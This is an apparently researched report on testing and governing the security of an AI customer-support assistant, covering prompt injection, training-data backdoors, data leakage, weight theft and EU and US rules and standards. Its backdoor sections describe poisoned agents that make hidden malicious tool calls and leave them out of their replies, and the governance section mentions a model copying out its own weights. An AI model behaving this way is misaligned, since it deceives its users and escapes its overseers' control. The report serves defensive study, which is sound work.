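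People can also find attacks in large numbers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analysed a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. An attempt generally succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user did not reveal it. Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks. However, they could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand, which few real attackers could do.

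Newer models resist human attackers much better. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from this contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In the 2025 study, humans found successful attacks in all of a selected set of cases, while automated search found them in only 69%. By late 2026, however, the strongest automated attackers may be the harder test. A company whose red team finds nothing in a week therefore learns less about its system's security than it would have a year earlier.

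Defences have improved too, although their developers now have to meet a higher standard. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on a small model succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged across existing defences, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to many defences looking for suspicious text instead of checking whether an action serves the user's task, and proposes a defence that reasons about whether it does. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for running many attacks against many defences, reports that a defence that does well on one set of tests often fails on others. Buyers should therefore ask which tests a vendor did not use during development.

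### Looking for a backdoor (T2)

A backdoor is an extreme case of the same problem, because the attacker has deliberately made the harmful input rare. It would help to know how many poisoned tickets an attack takes, since the company might notice thousands but not dozens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 72 language models, trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

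In fine-tuning, the stage that T2 exploits, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so the company cannot rely on diluting an attack with clean tickets. However, further training on clean data weakened some backdoors. The study did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

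*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) studied a backdoor closer to T2. When the trigger is present, the agent makes an extra, malicious tool call and doesn't mention it in its reply. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Treating 750 as a safe number of suspicious tickets would be risky, because the threshold may well depend on the model and on the behaviour the attacker wants, as the lower figure for gibberish suggests. On the other hand, the attacker in this study wrote both sides of every conversation, while a customer who submits tickets has to get the company's staff to write the harmful reply.

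The outcome could also depend on chance. Four runs with the same mix of data finished with almost the same training error, but the backdoor activated on 23% of triggered requests in one run and 99.7% in another. A clean test result for one fine-tuned assistant is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the company trains both on the same tickets.

Standard safety benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, but three other methods did:

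- *Monitoring tool calls.* A program outside the model inspects each call before it runs. It caught every instance of the malicious call, though the study used only one such call, and it also flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. For an assistant that makes 3,000 calls a day, that would be about 52 false alarms daily.
- *Random sampling.* Testers raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, and watch for the malicious call without knowing the trigger. One model made it in about 1.3% of ordinary requests, so a tester would need roughly 230 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A further round of training by the attacker halved this leak, which doubles the number of prompts.
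- *Comparison with a clean model.* Testers train a second model by the same recipe on harmless data and compare the weights.

Pallakonda and colleagues consider the comparison impractical for ordinary users, who rarely know how a publisher trained a model. For T2, the company is in a better position because it did the fine-tuning itself, but it has difficulty finding enough tickets that it can be sure are clean. It might use tickets submitted before it announced the assistant, when an attacker had less reason to submit poisoned ones.

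Other scanners try to work out the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the rule for clean runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, because only 13 clean models were tested. If the manager thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor and the scanner never raised false alarms, a clean scan would reduce that chance to about 1.3%, but only for backdoors like those in the study. The scanner was less reliable when the hidden behaviour was more varied, such as writing insecure code.

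A scan can be useful even if it does not find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases close in meaning to the trigger of a known backdoored model, although none of them activated the backdoor. The support company could search its ticket archive for similar phrases and check whether they come from a few accounts.

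### Looking for leaked customer data (T4)

In an extraction test, a tester sends the assistant many prompts and searches the answers for text from the tickets. The company can automate the search because it has the ticket archive. A clean result doesn't prove that the text can't be extracted, because someone else may find a better prompt.

The company can measure memorisation more sensitively by planting fake records before fine-tuning. For example, it could invent a customer with a random six-digit code, then rank all one million possible codes by the probability the tuned model assigns them. If the invented code ranks in the top ten, which would happen by luck once in 100,000 times, the model has memorised it. The tester doesn't need to find a prompt that extracts the code.

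A membership-inference test shows whether someone who already has a ticket could tell that the company trained on it. Models usually predict text from their training data better than similar new text, so the tester compares the model's errors on training tickets with its errors on tickets left out of training. Knowing that a ticket was in the training data may be harmless for a parcel company, but for a clinic it could reveal that somebody was a patient. The tester should report how many training tickets the test identifies when it wrongly flags very few others, because a test with an average accuracy of 51% can still identify a handful of customers almost with certainty. Nasr and colleagues list defences against membership inference among those that researchers have repeatedly broken with stronger attacks.

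A check outside the model may again be easier to defend than the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract embedded secrets from systems with nine different sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. For T4, such a filter could compare answers with a list of customers' email addresses and phone numbers, but it would be less likely to catch a paraphrase of someone's complaint about a medical device.

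### Proofs within a stated bound

With certified robustness, the analyst proves that no attack within some limit can succeed. *Randomised smoothing*, a well-known method for image classifiers, shows how this is possible. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has at least a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than

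σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, this distance is about 1.16, measured across all the pixels together.

The program has to estimate *p* from a sample, so it uses statistics much like those for clean trials, and the certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong. The statistics are sound here because the program samples the noise itself, so an attacker who chooses the image still can't control the noise.

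The guarantee is of little use for T3, because the attacker writes the whole document and isn't limited to small changes, and one word, such as "not", can reverse what a sentence means. *Differential privacy* offers a more useful kind of proof for T4. During training, a program limits the influence of each ticket and adds noise, so that including any one ticket changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where the developer chooses ε. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, so a membership-inference test that wrongly flags 1% of tickets outside the training set can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of those in it. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee is almost meaningless. A certificate that says only "differentially private" is therefore not enough. The company would need to know ε and whether the guarantee covers one ticket or one customer,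 who may have written 50.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some important theoretical results that appear to show testing is hopeless depend on assumptions that do not always fit the support assistant.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key, which lets it make tiny changes to any application and so reverse the decision. The paper proves two main results:

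- *If the bank can only query the model*, the firm can add a backdoor to any classifier. Roughly speaking, the model checks whether the application contains a valid digital signature, hidden in details such as the last digits of the loan amount. Finding an input that sets off the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature.
- *If the bank can also inspect the weights and training data*, the firm can still hide a backdoor in certain simple types of model by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Detecting it would require an efficient solution to mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

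Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the second result for the large neural networks behind today's language models. Both results concern an attacker who trains the model, so they apply to the company's recorded assumption that the base model's developer planted no backdoor. They suggest that no test could fully replace that assumption. They do not show that a customer could plant an undetectable backdoor by sending tickets.

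Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only poison labelled examples has much less power. The model learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs by training on these examples, so a defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples could learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the model cannot learn it through training either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

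This is good news about T2 in principle, but the defender needs examples known to contain the trigger, and a company that suspects nothing has none. The proof is most relevant after an incident, when investigators have many strange refunds and want to know what triggered them.

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It goes roughly as follows:

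1. Assume prompts can be any length, so that infinitely many of them violate a given policy.
2. Choose a large number, say a million. Only finitely many computer programs are at most a million bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompts must therefore be too complex for any program of that length to output.
3. Suppose a checker could verify this fact about one particular prompt.
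4. Someone could then write a short program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt. The program needs only about 20 bits to store the number a million, plus a fixed amount of code.
5. A short program would then have output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact.

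Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow from the steps above. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about how complex a prompt is, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing its complexity. A filter that rejected every message would be useless, but it would stop all harmful prompts, so the conclusion needs a further premise about which prompts a system must accept. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. In one of its two cases, the checker works correctly and fails to verify the statement only because the statement is false.

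Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't show how often attacks succeed or how hard they are to find, and NIST acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing one. The conclusion also doesn't affect a claim such as "the payment software pays no refund above €200", because that software never has to recognise a hostile prompt. NIST's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when one fails. This advice is sensible, but the experiments by Nasr and colleagues support it better than the theorem does.

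### Why test anyway

These limits don't affect a test that refutes a claim, and the team can also see from the failure where to put a restriction or a human check.

Tests are also useful for comparing models. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon and 99 against Kimi K3, a large enough difference to influence the choice of a base model, whatever the true rates are in the field. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A small company could therefore get more from a few attacks that beat a strong model than from many that beat a weak one.

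A fixed set of stored attacks can catch a *regression*, an update that makes something worse. Suppose 12 of 300 stored attacks succeed against the current assistant and 30 of 300 succeed against the version fine-tuned on this month's tickets. If the trials are independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the team should hold back the new version and find out what changed. Neither the 4% nor the 10% success rate predicts how well an adaptive attacker would do. But the stored attacks take little effort to run after every change, and the team can add each new attack that works.

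## What can governance documents prove?

Governance documents record what counts as a fault, who may launch a system despite its weaknesses, and why they thought the risk worth taking. Test logs don't show these decisions. For example, a log may show that the support assistant refunded €40 for a late parcel, but whether that was a fault depends on the company's refund policy. Governance documents also contain many statements about how a developer built and tested a model, but these are much weaker evidence because outsiders can seldom check them.

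### From model cards to risk reports

Researchers created the early documentation formats to get developers to describe models and data in a standard way. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, dates FactSheets and Dataset Nutrition Labels to 2018, model cards to 2019 and datasheets for datasets to 2021.

None of a model card's nine sections is about security, although an author may mention an attack under ethical considerations. A datasheet is a list of questions about why someone collected a dataset, how they cleaned it and who maintains it. The support company could use one to record that its tickets contain personal data, which is relevant to T4. One question comes close to T2: can other people contribute to the dataset, and will anyone validate what they add? It was probably written with helpful volunteers in mind, but it would also be worth asking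 about the ticket archive.

Companies now produce several longer kinds of document as well:

| Document | Subject | Typical content on security |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model | At most a remark among the risks and harms |
| Datasheet | One dataset | Sources, cleaning, sensitive data |
| System card | A model together with its filters, tools and instructions | Risks, protective measures and results of the developer's tests |
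| Safety framework | A developer's rules for all its most advanced models | Capabilities that would make a model dangerous, and the protections each would require |
| Risk report | The risk from particular models | The threats considered, the evidence, and an argument that the risk is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 records | An organisation's management of AI | Risk assessments, chosen controls, internal audits |

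Nathanson and colleagues cite four of OpenAI's system cards, including those for GPT-4o and GPT-5, as documents that remain largely descriptive. Even a card full of test results can be largely descriptive if the developer keeps the prompts private and nobody else can repeat the tests. The support company would learn little about T3 from an entry such as "the model resists 99% of prompt injections" without details of the attacks used in the test.

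A safety framework is mostly a set of promises about future models. A template from METR (2025) has headings for resources, risk culture, incident response, record keeping, public documentation and updates. A risk report applies these promises to an existing model. The public may not see the full report, since an earlier version of METR's template provides for publishing summaries of model reports "as necessary".

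ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the organisation instead of the model. A company that follows it keeps records of its AI policy, risk assessments and internal audits, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it chose and justifies the ones it left out. The support company's records might show that somebody assessed T2 in March, decided that staff should screen new tickets, and checked in June that they were doing so. A certificate would show that an auditor found this management system in order. The screening might still miss every poisoned ticket, because a well-run company can choose a control that doesn't work.

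### How complete and accurate are they?

Many developers publish model cards that omit risks and limitations. Appel cites a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues. Fewer than half of the models studied had a card. Developers filled in the sections on training and citation most often, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. The study covered a broad population of models, so it is probably weak evidence about the long documents that leading developers publish today.

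Accuracy is harder to measure than completeness, because false statements are harder to spot than blank sections. For ordinary software, Appel cites a 2020 survey of 146 practitioners, who commonly found errors and missing information in documentation, mainly because nobody had time to write it properly. Researchers rarely compare entries with the things they describe, but Jewitt and colleagues did so when they counted missing licence files on Hugging Face, and the results were poor.

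Other comparisons involve only documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares what companies had written with the measures in a draft of the European code. This kind of work can show that a developer has never promised to protect its model weights, but finding out whether a developer keeps such a promise requires looking inside the company.

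### A proposal to add security fields

Appel proposes adding security to the existing documentation formats, based on a literature review. The review drew on a Google Scholar search for work since 2019 on machine-learning documentation, machine-learning security and ordinary software documentation. Appel found that the established formats had no dedicated security section and that practitioners had little awareness of security. In one reviewed study, almost two thirds of the practitioners interviewed rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the attacks the interviewers mentioned, which included poisoning and evasion.

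The new section of a model card would have five parts:

- *Risk analysis*: how sensitive the data is, who will have access to the model, and what an attacker could gain.
- *Training and evaluation data*: where it came from, and whether anyone sanitised it.
- *Model security*: whether the developer has inspected the model for tampering or added a watermark.
- *Stealing and inference*: limits on the number of queries, checks on user behaviour, and secure storage.
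- *Security testing*: whether anyone has attacked the model, and with what results.

Datasheets would gain four questions, such as whether there is a list of known successful attacks on the dataset.

The risk analysis amounts to a rudimentary threat model and is probably the most valuable part. A developer who has to write down what an attacker could gain from an assistant that pays refunds may well think of T3. Most other fields record only whether a measure exists. "Training data sanitised: yes" would be true even if someone had only deleted a few duplicate tickets. The testing field requires results, but the proposal does not require the hash of the model that was attacked, so a reader could not be sure that the results still apply.

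Appel acknowledges several problems. Published details of a defence may help attackers. The person filling in the form may lack the information, so entries could be incomplete or even false. Developers who ignore the current forms will probably ignore longer ones.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal, but Appel suggests a sensible way to do it. A company would require some employees to use the new form, then have testers launch the same attacks on systems documented with and without it. If the attacks succeeded equally often on both, the form would have improved the documentation but not the systems' security.

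### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extensive duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must make these systems resilient to attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

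For a system like the support assistant, those categories would cover T1, T2 and T4, and arguably T3, since a model that obeys a planted document has made a mistake. But a list of attacks is only part of a threat model, and a provider cannot tell from Article 15 whether its system must withstand a bored customer or a criminal gang that can spend months on an attack. Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to add the level of robustness and cybersecurity that they tested for and that can be expected. Neither article sets a scale for cybersecurity, so a buyer may be unable to compare two providers' statements.

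The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to document a system's intended purpose, the provenance of its training data and the reasons for key design choices. They must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the responsible people. The only item specifically about security is "cybersecurity measures put in place", and a provider could answer it with a list of products it has bought. However, the item on testing also covers the metrics for compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including cybersecurity. A regulator could therefore argue that the signed logs must include attacks.

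A checklist can weaken even a duty to test. *Article 15*, guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, so a provider could truthfully answer yes even if its system failed every test.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in its Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation also simplifies documentation for smaller firms. The support assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk,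 but a similar assistant that screened job applicants would.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is much closer to a framework that starts from threats. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet the Act's rules for such models. Those rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. The security part is only for the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties it covers.

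The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's text. A developer that signs the code must set a *security goal*, which specifies the threat actors its measures are meant to withstand. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining how its measures meet the goal. It must also justify replacing any of the code's listed measures with another.

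The measures mainly concern T5, the theft of weights. They include encryption, a register of every device that holds the weights, and alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. Insider threats include the model itself, so developers must use isolated environments to reduce the risk that it copies out its own weights. T2 gets one line, on checking training data for signs of tampering.

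Developers must also obtain evidence that the measures work. The code provides for red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, tests of staff integrity and, where a developer lacks the expertise, independent reviews. The words "as appropriate" leave the developer some discretion over most of these. For tests of the model's dangerous capabilities, the report must include the results, the scoring method and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples help a reader understand a test but are too few to verify the score. If the developer had graded 10% of the outputs wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that all five samples had been graded correctly. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

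The code is still less exact than the rating on a safe, because the developer writes its own security goal and does not have to state how long an attacker would need. A developer could decide not to expect attacks from foreign intelligence services, but it would have to record that decision where a regulator could challenge it.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including securing unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. When these developers release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments,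 the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so even a very large refund fraud is unlikely to qualify.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, considers the required frameworks identical to California's. The New York State Senate's text is worded a little more strongly, though, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. New York also has a new office that can write further rules, and another bill published by the New York State Senate would require it to set minimum standards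 for the frameworks by 1 July 2028. At present, in both states, a developer with a weak framework can comply by publishing it and following it.

| Rule | Threat model | Evidence | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Partial: attacks, but no attackers | None; providers must make the system secure | Accuracy, in the instructions for use; Article 13 adds robustness and cybersecurity |
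| AI Act, Annex IV | None, though providers describe how they manage risk | Signed test logs, possibly including attacks | Purpose, data, design and security measures |
| EU code of practice | The threat actors to withstand | Test results, samples and some security testing | The measures, and how they meet the goal |
| California's SB 53 | None for security; thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | How the developer approaches ten topics |
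| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The same topics, "in detail" |

### What a document can settle

Some facts about a system exist only because someone with the authority to decide them wrote them down. Testing cannot reveal these facts, but a document can fully establish them.

Intended use is one thing governance documents can prove. Testing can show that a company's assistant refunds late parcels, but only the company can say whether it should. The EU code extends this to a whole model by requiring developers to specify the principles it should follow, how it should prioritise different instructions and which topics it should refuse. A tester can then call an answer a failure without arguing about what the developer meant.

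Governance documents can also establish *accountability*. If a test log has no name on it, everyone can later say they assumed someone else had read it. Under Annex IV, a responsible person signs each report. Signing gives that person a reason to read the report first, and investigators will know whom to ask, though the signature doesn't make the result more accurate.

A document can also record the *reasons for accepting a risk*. Suppose the search for backdoors in the tuned model is inconclusive and the manager launches the assistant anyway. The record might read: "Accepted on 3 March. A backdoor could cost at most €1,500 a day in refunds, because the payment software enforces the limits. Review if anyone raises the limits or gives the assistant another tool." Two years later, an engineer who wants to let the assistant change delivery addresses can see that the old decision would not cover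 that change. The EU code similarly requires a developer to explain why the risk from its model is acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail, and update its report if one of them occurs.

Finally, a document can contain a *commitment* that someone can enforce. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises a particular test before release, the developer violates the law by skipping it, even if the model would have passed. In Europe, the 2026 regulation lets the AI Office make a company's commitments legally binding for the AI systems that the office supervises directly. The office can then fine the company for breaking them and add daily penalties until the company complies. The support company can get some of the same benefit from a contract in which, for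 example, its payment supplier promises to give notice before changing how the software enforces refund limits.

### Taking the publisher's word

Most entries in these documents, though, are claims about what happened inside another company, such as "We removed malicious text from the training data." Recording such a claim does not prove it. When Nathanson and colleagues tried to complete their bill of materials for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many of the questions required information that was unpublished or unverified.

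A statement on a model card can be wrong without anyone lying. The author may have copied it from the previous version's card, or asked an engineer who remembered the plan rather than what the team did. The developer also chooses which tests to report. If a team runs 20 attacks and publishes only the 15 that failed, every published sentence may be true even though the card omits the five attacks that succeeded.

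The best reply to this objection is that the law can punish false statements. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The New York law also penalizes false statements, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties that large presumably lead a company's lawyers to check its statements more carefully. Investigators in California could also compare a redacted document with the full version, which the developer must keep for five years.

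This gives the statements some weight, but the money is unlikely to be the main deterrent. For a company that earns over $500 million a year, $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue, and the company pays only if someone discovers the falsehood. Discovery is more likely under California's law, which protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation, than under the RAISE Act, which has no such protection.

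Liability may also encourage vagueness. A cautious lawyer might delete "No single employee can copy the weights" because it could be false, and keep "We take a layered approach to protecting our weights", which is less useful but can hardly be false. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a similar reason to promise less. New York's requirement of detail discourages vagueness, as does the EU's 2026 regulation, under which the AI Office can fine a company it supervises for incomplete as well as incorrect answers to requests.

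The Californian law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair, but it means the law mainly discourages dishonesty and carelessness. A developer that sincerely and reasonably believes its model has no backdoor may say so even if the model has one.

The support company gets little protection from these laws. A false claim about the origin of a small open-weight model's training data would not normally concern catastrophic risk, and the publisher may be too small for the rules on large developers. Many open models also come under licences such as Apache 2.0, which provide the work "as is", without warranties, so the company may have nobody to sue if the model card is wrong.

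It can still distinguish the publisher's statements from facts it has checked. Nathanson and colleagues suggest attaching a source and a level of confidence to each entry, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. For the base model, the manager might then read "Weights: hash checked by our own server" on one line and "Training data: filtered for malicious text, according to the publisher; not verified" on the next. The second entry belongs with the threat model's assumptions, next to the assumption that the base model's developer planted no backdoor.

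## How do security standards link threats to evidence?

Instead of taking a publisher's word, the manager could ask whether the assistant meets a recognised security standard. Several now exist for AI, and many are less than a year old or still in draft. One way to compare them is to check whether a reader can trace a named threat to a control that should stop it, and then to something an assessor can inspect to see whether it does. For T1, the threat is a tampered model file, the control would be a signed list of hashes, and the evidence would be the log of comparisons against that list.

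### From a threat to a control

The first step is easiest in a guide arranged by attack, such as ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October for organisations of every size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, describing the possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate the attack. An annex maps attacks to lifecycle stages and assets, much like the threat table for the support assistant. However, the standard is guidance, so it gives assessors no list of requirements to check. According to the commentary, it also largely disregards insiders. This is a serious gap for T5, the theft of the tuned weights, because an employee with the storage password is well placed to copy them.

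OWASP's *AI Exchange* covers similar topics in 383 pages of free guidance. OWASP credits it with shaping both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, so finding the same threats in all three is not independent confirmation that the list is complete.

US federal agencies generally choose their security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue for information systems of all kinds. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* explains how to secure AI within that process. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess* explains that SAFE-AI maps the threats in ATLAS to four elements of a system and draws its controls from SP 800-53. This lets an agency link attacks that are new to its auditors to controls they already know how to check.

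NIST is building a similar link itself, in the form of control *overlays*. An overlay adapts a general set of controls to a particular kind of system. An annotated outline from NIST (2026) describes three steps:

1. Match the attacks in NIST's 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls an organisation should already have, because they belong to NIST's standard set for systems of moderate impact.
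3. Tailor the controls to a use, such as predicting when machines will break down or screening job applicants.

The outline covers 11 controls in detail and proposes 48 more. Each of the 11 is labeled with the codes of the attacks it addresses, so a reader can trace the link in either direction. This is the most explicit link in any of these frameworks, though some of it is unfinished. For example, NIST proposes automatic voltage regulation as a control but has not yet explained which attack on a model it would stop.

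The overlays are also behind schedule. NIST planned to issue the first two volumes as drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline on 20 October, when NIST updated the page to adopt the government's new term for AI. The outline covers only predictive AI. The volumes on generative AI and agents, which the support company would need, come later. NIST will also have to check the attack codes against the new edition of its taxonomy, now in draft.

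NIST's other project, the Cyber AI Profile, starts instead from the 106 outcomes in NIST's general framework for managing cybersecurity risk. These outcomes come under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) propose a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome under each of three aims: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. They drew the content from published literature, experts and public working sessions, and they call setting the priorities "a subjective exercise".

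One high-priority outcome asks organisations to "identify business outcomes that rely on AI systems" and tell the relevant teams. The support company could meet this with a note to the finance department that the assistant now issues refunds. The note would be useful, but the outcome doesn't specify which attack it helps to prevent. The profile cites threat lists, but too broadly to be much help. Under the aim of securing AI systems, the first eight governance outcomes all cite OWASP's entry on supply-chain risk, although they range from understanding the organisation's mission to setting its tolerance for risk. The profile is an early draft, so its content may improve. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (the project's new name), NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026 and is reviewing comments.

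The European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), divides its 13 principles into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a requirement, marked by the word "shall", and the other 23 are only recommendations. The standard is final, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI developed it from British government guidance after consulting industry, governments and academics.

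ETSI does not match individual provisions to individual attacks, although most of its principles open with a list of references, often including ATLAS or the AI Exchange. A few provisions explain the threat they address. For example, one on programming interfaces suggests limiting how fast customers can query a model, to hinder attackers who want to reverse engineer or poison it. Indirect prompt injection, the method behind T3, appears only in the introduction.

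### From a control to something an assessor can inspect

ETSI's provision that developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" easily passes the second half of the test. An assessor can check the files against the published hashes in minutes, and two assessors would get the same answer.

The provision most relevant to T3 is harder to assess. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its permissions on them must be "only provided as required for functionality" and somebody must assess their risks. The support company could give an assessor a list of the assistant's permissions, with a reason and a risk assessment for each. It could also let the assessor use the assistant's own account to request a €201 refund, one euro above the assistant's limit. Either might meet the provision, but only the refund request shows whether the limit works.

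ETSI leaves such questions to companion documents. TS 104 216 is meant to explain how to evaluate systems against the standard, but ETSI was still developing it in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An implementation guide, TR 104 128, is already available. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists the guide's examples, starting with a company chatbot for customers. Examples help a team understand what a provision requires, but they don't set a minimum. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a similar guide for the British code on which the standard is based, describes its scenarios as non-exhaustive.

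ETSI's TS 104 008 sets out a method for continuously auditing systems that change over time. It would suit an assistant that the company keeps fine-tuning, but CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) presents it as a way to support compliance with the AI Act rather than with EN 304 223. A planned ETSI report will apply EN 304 223 to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* lists deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and confidentiality among the report's topics, but not prompt injection.

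OWASP wrote its *AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* with assessors in mind, and it has locked version 1.0 so that nobody can alter the text an assessor has used. Work on version 1.01 continues separately. The standard's *Preface* lists four principles that every requirement follows. Three of them say that a requirement must apply to the AI itself, such as the data, model or agent, rather than to software in general, that it must directly mitigate an identified risk, and that an assessor must be able to check it objectively through testing, inspection or audit. Together, these three conditions require each requirement to link a threat to evidence, and they would presumably exclude a requirement to take "proportionate" measures.

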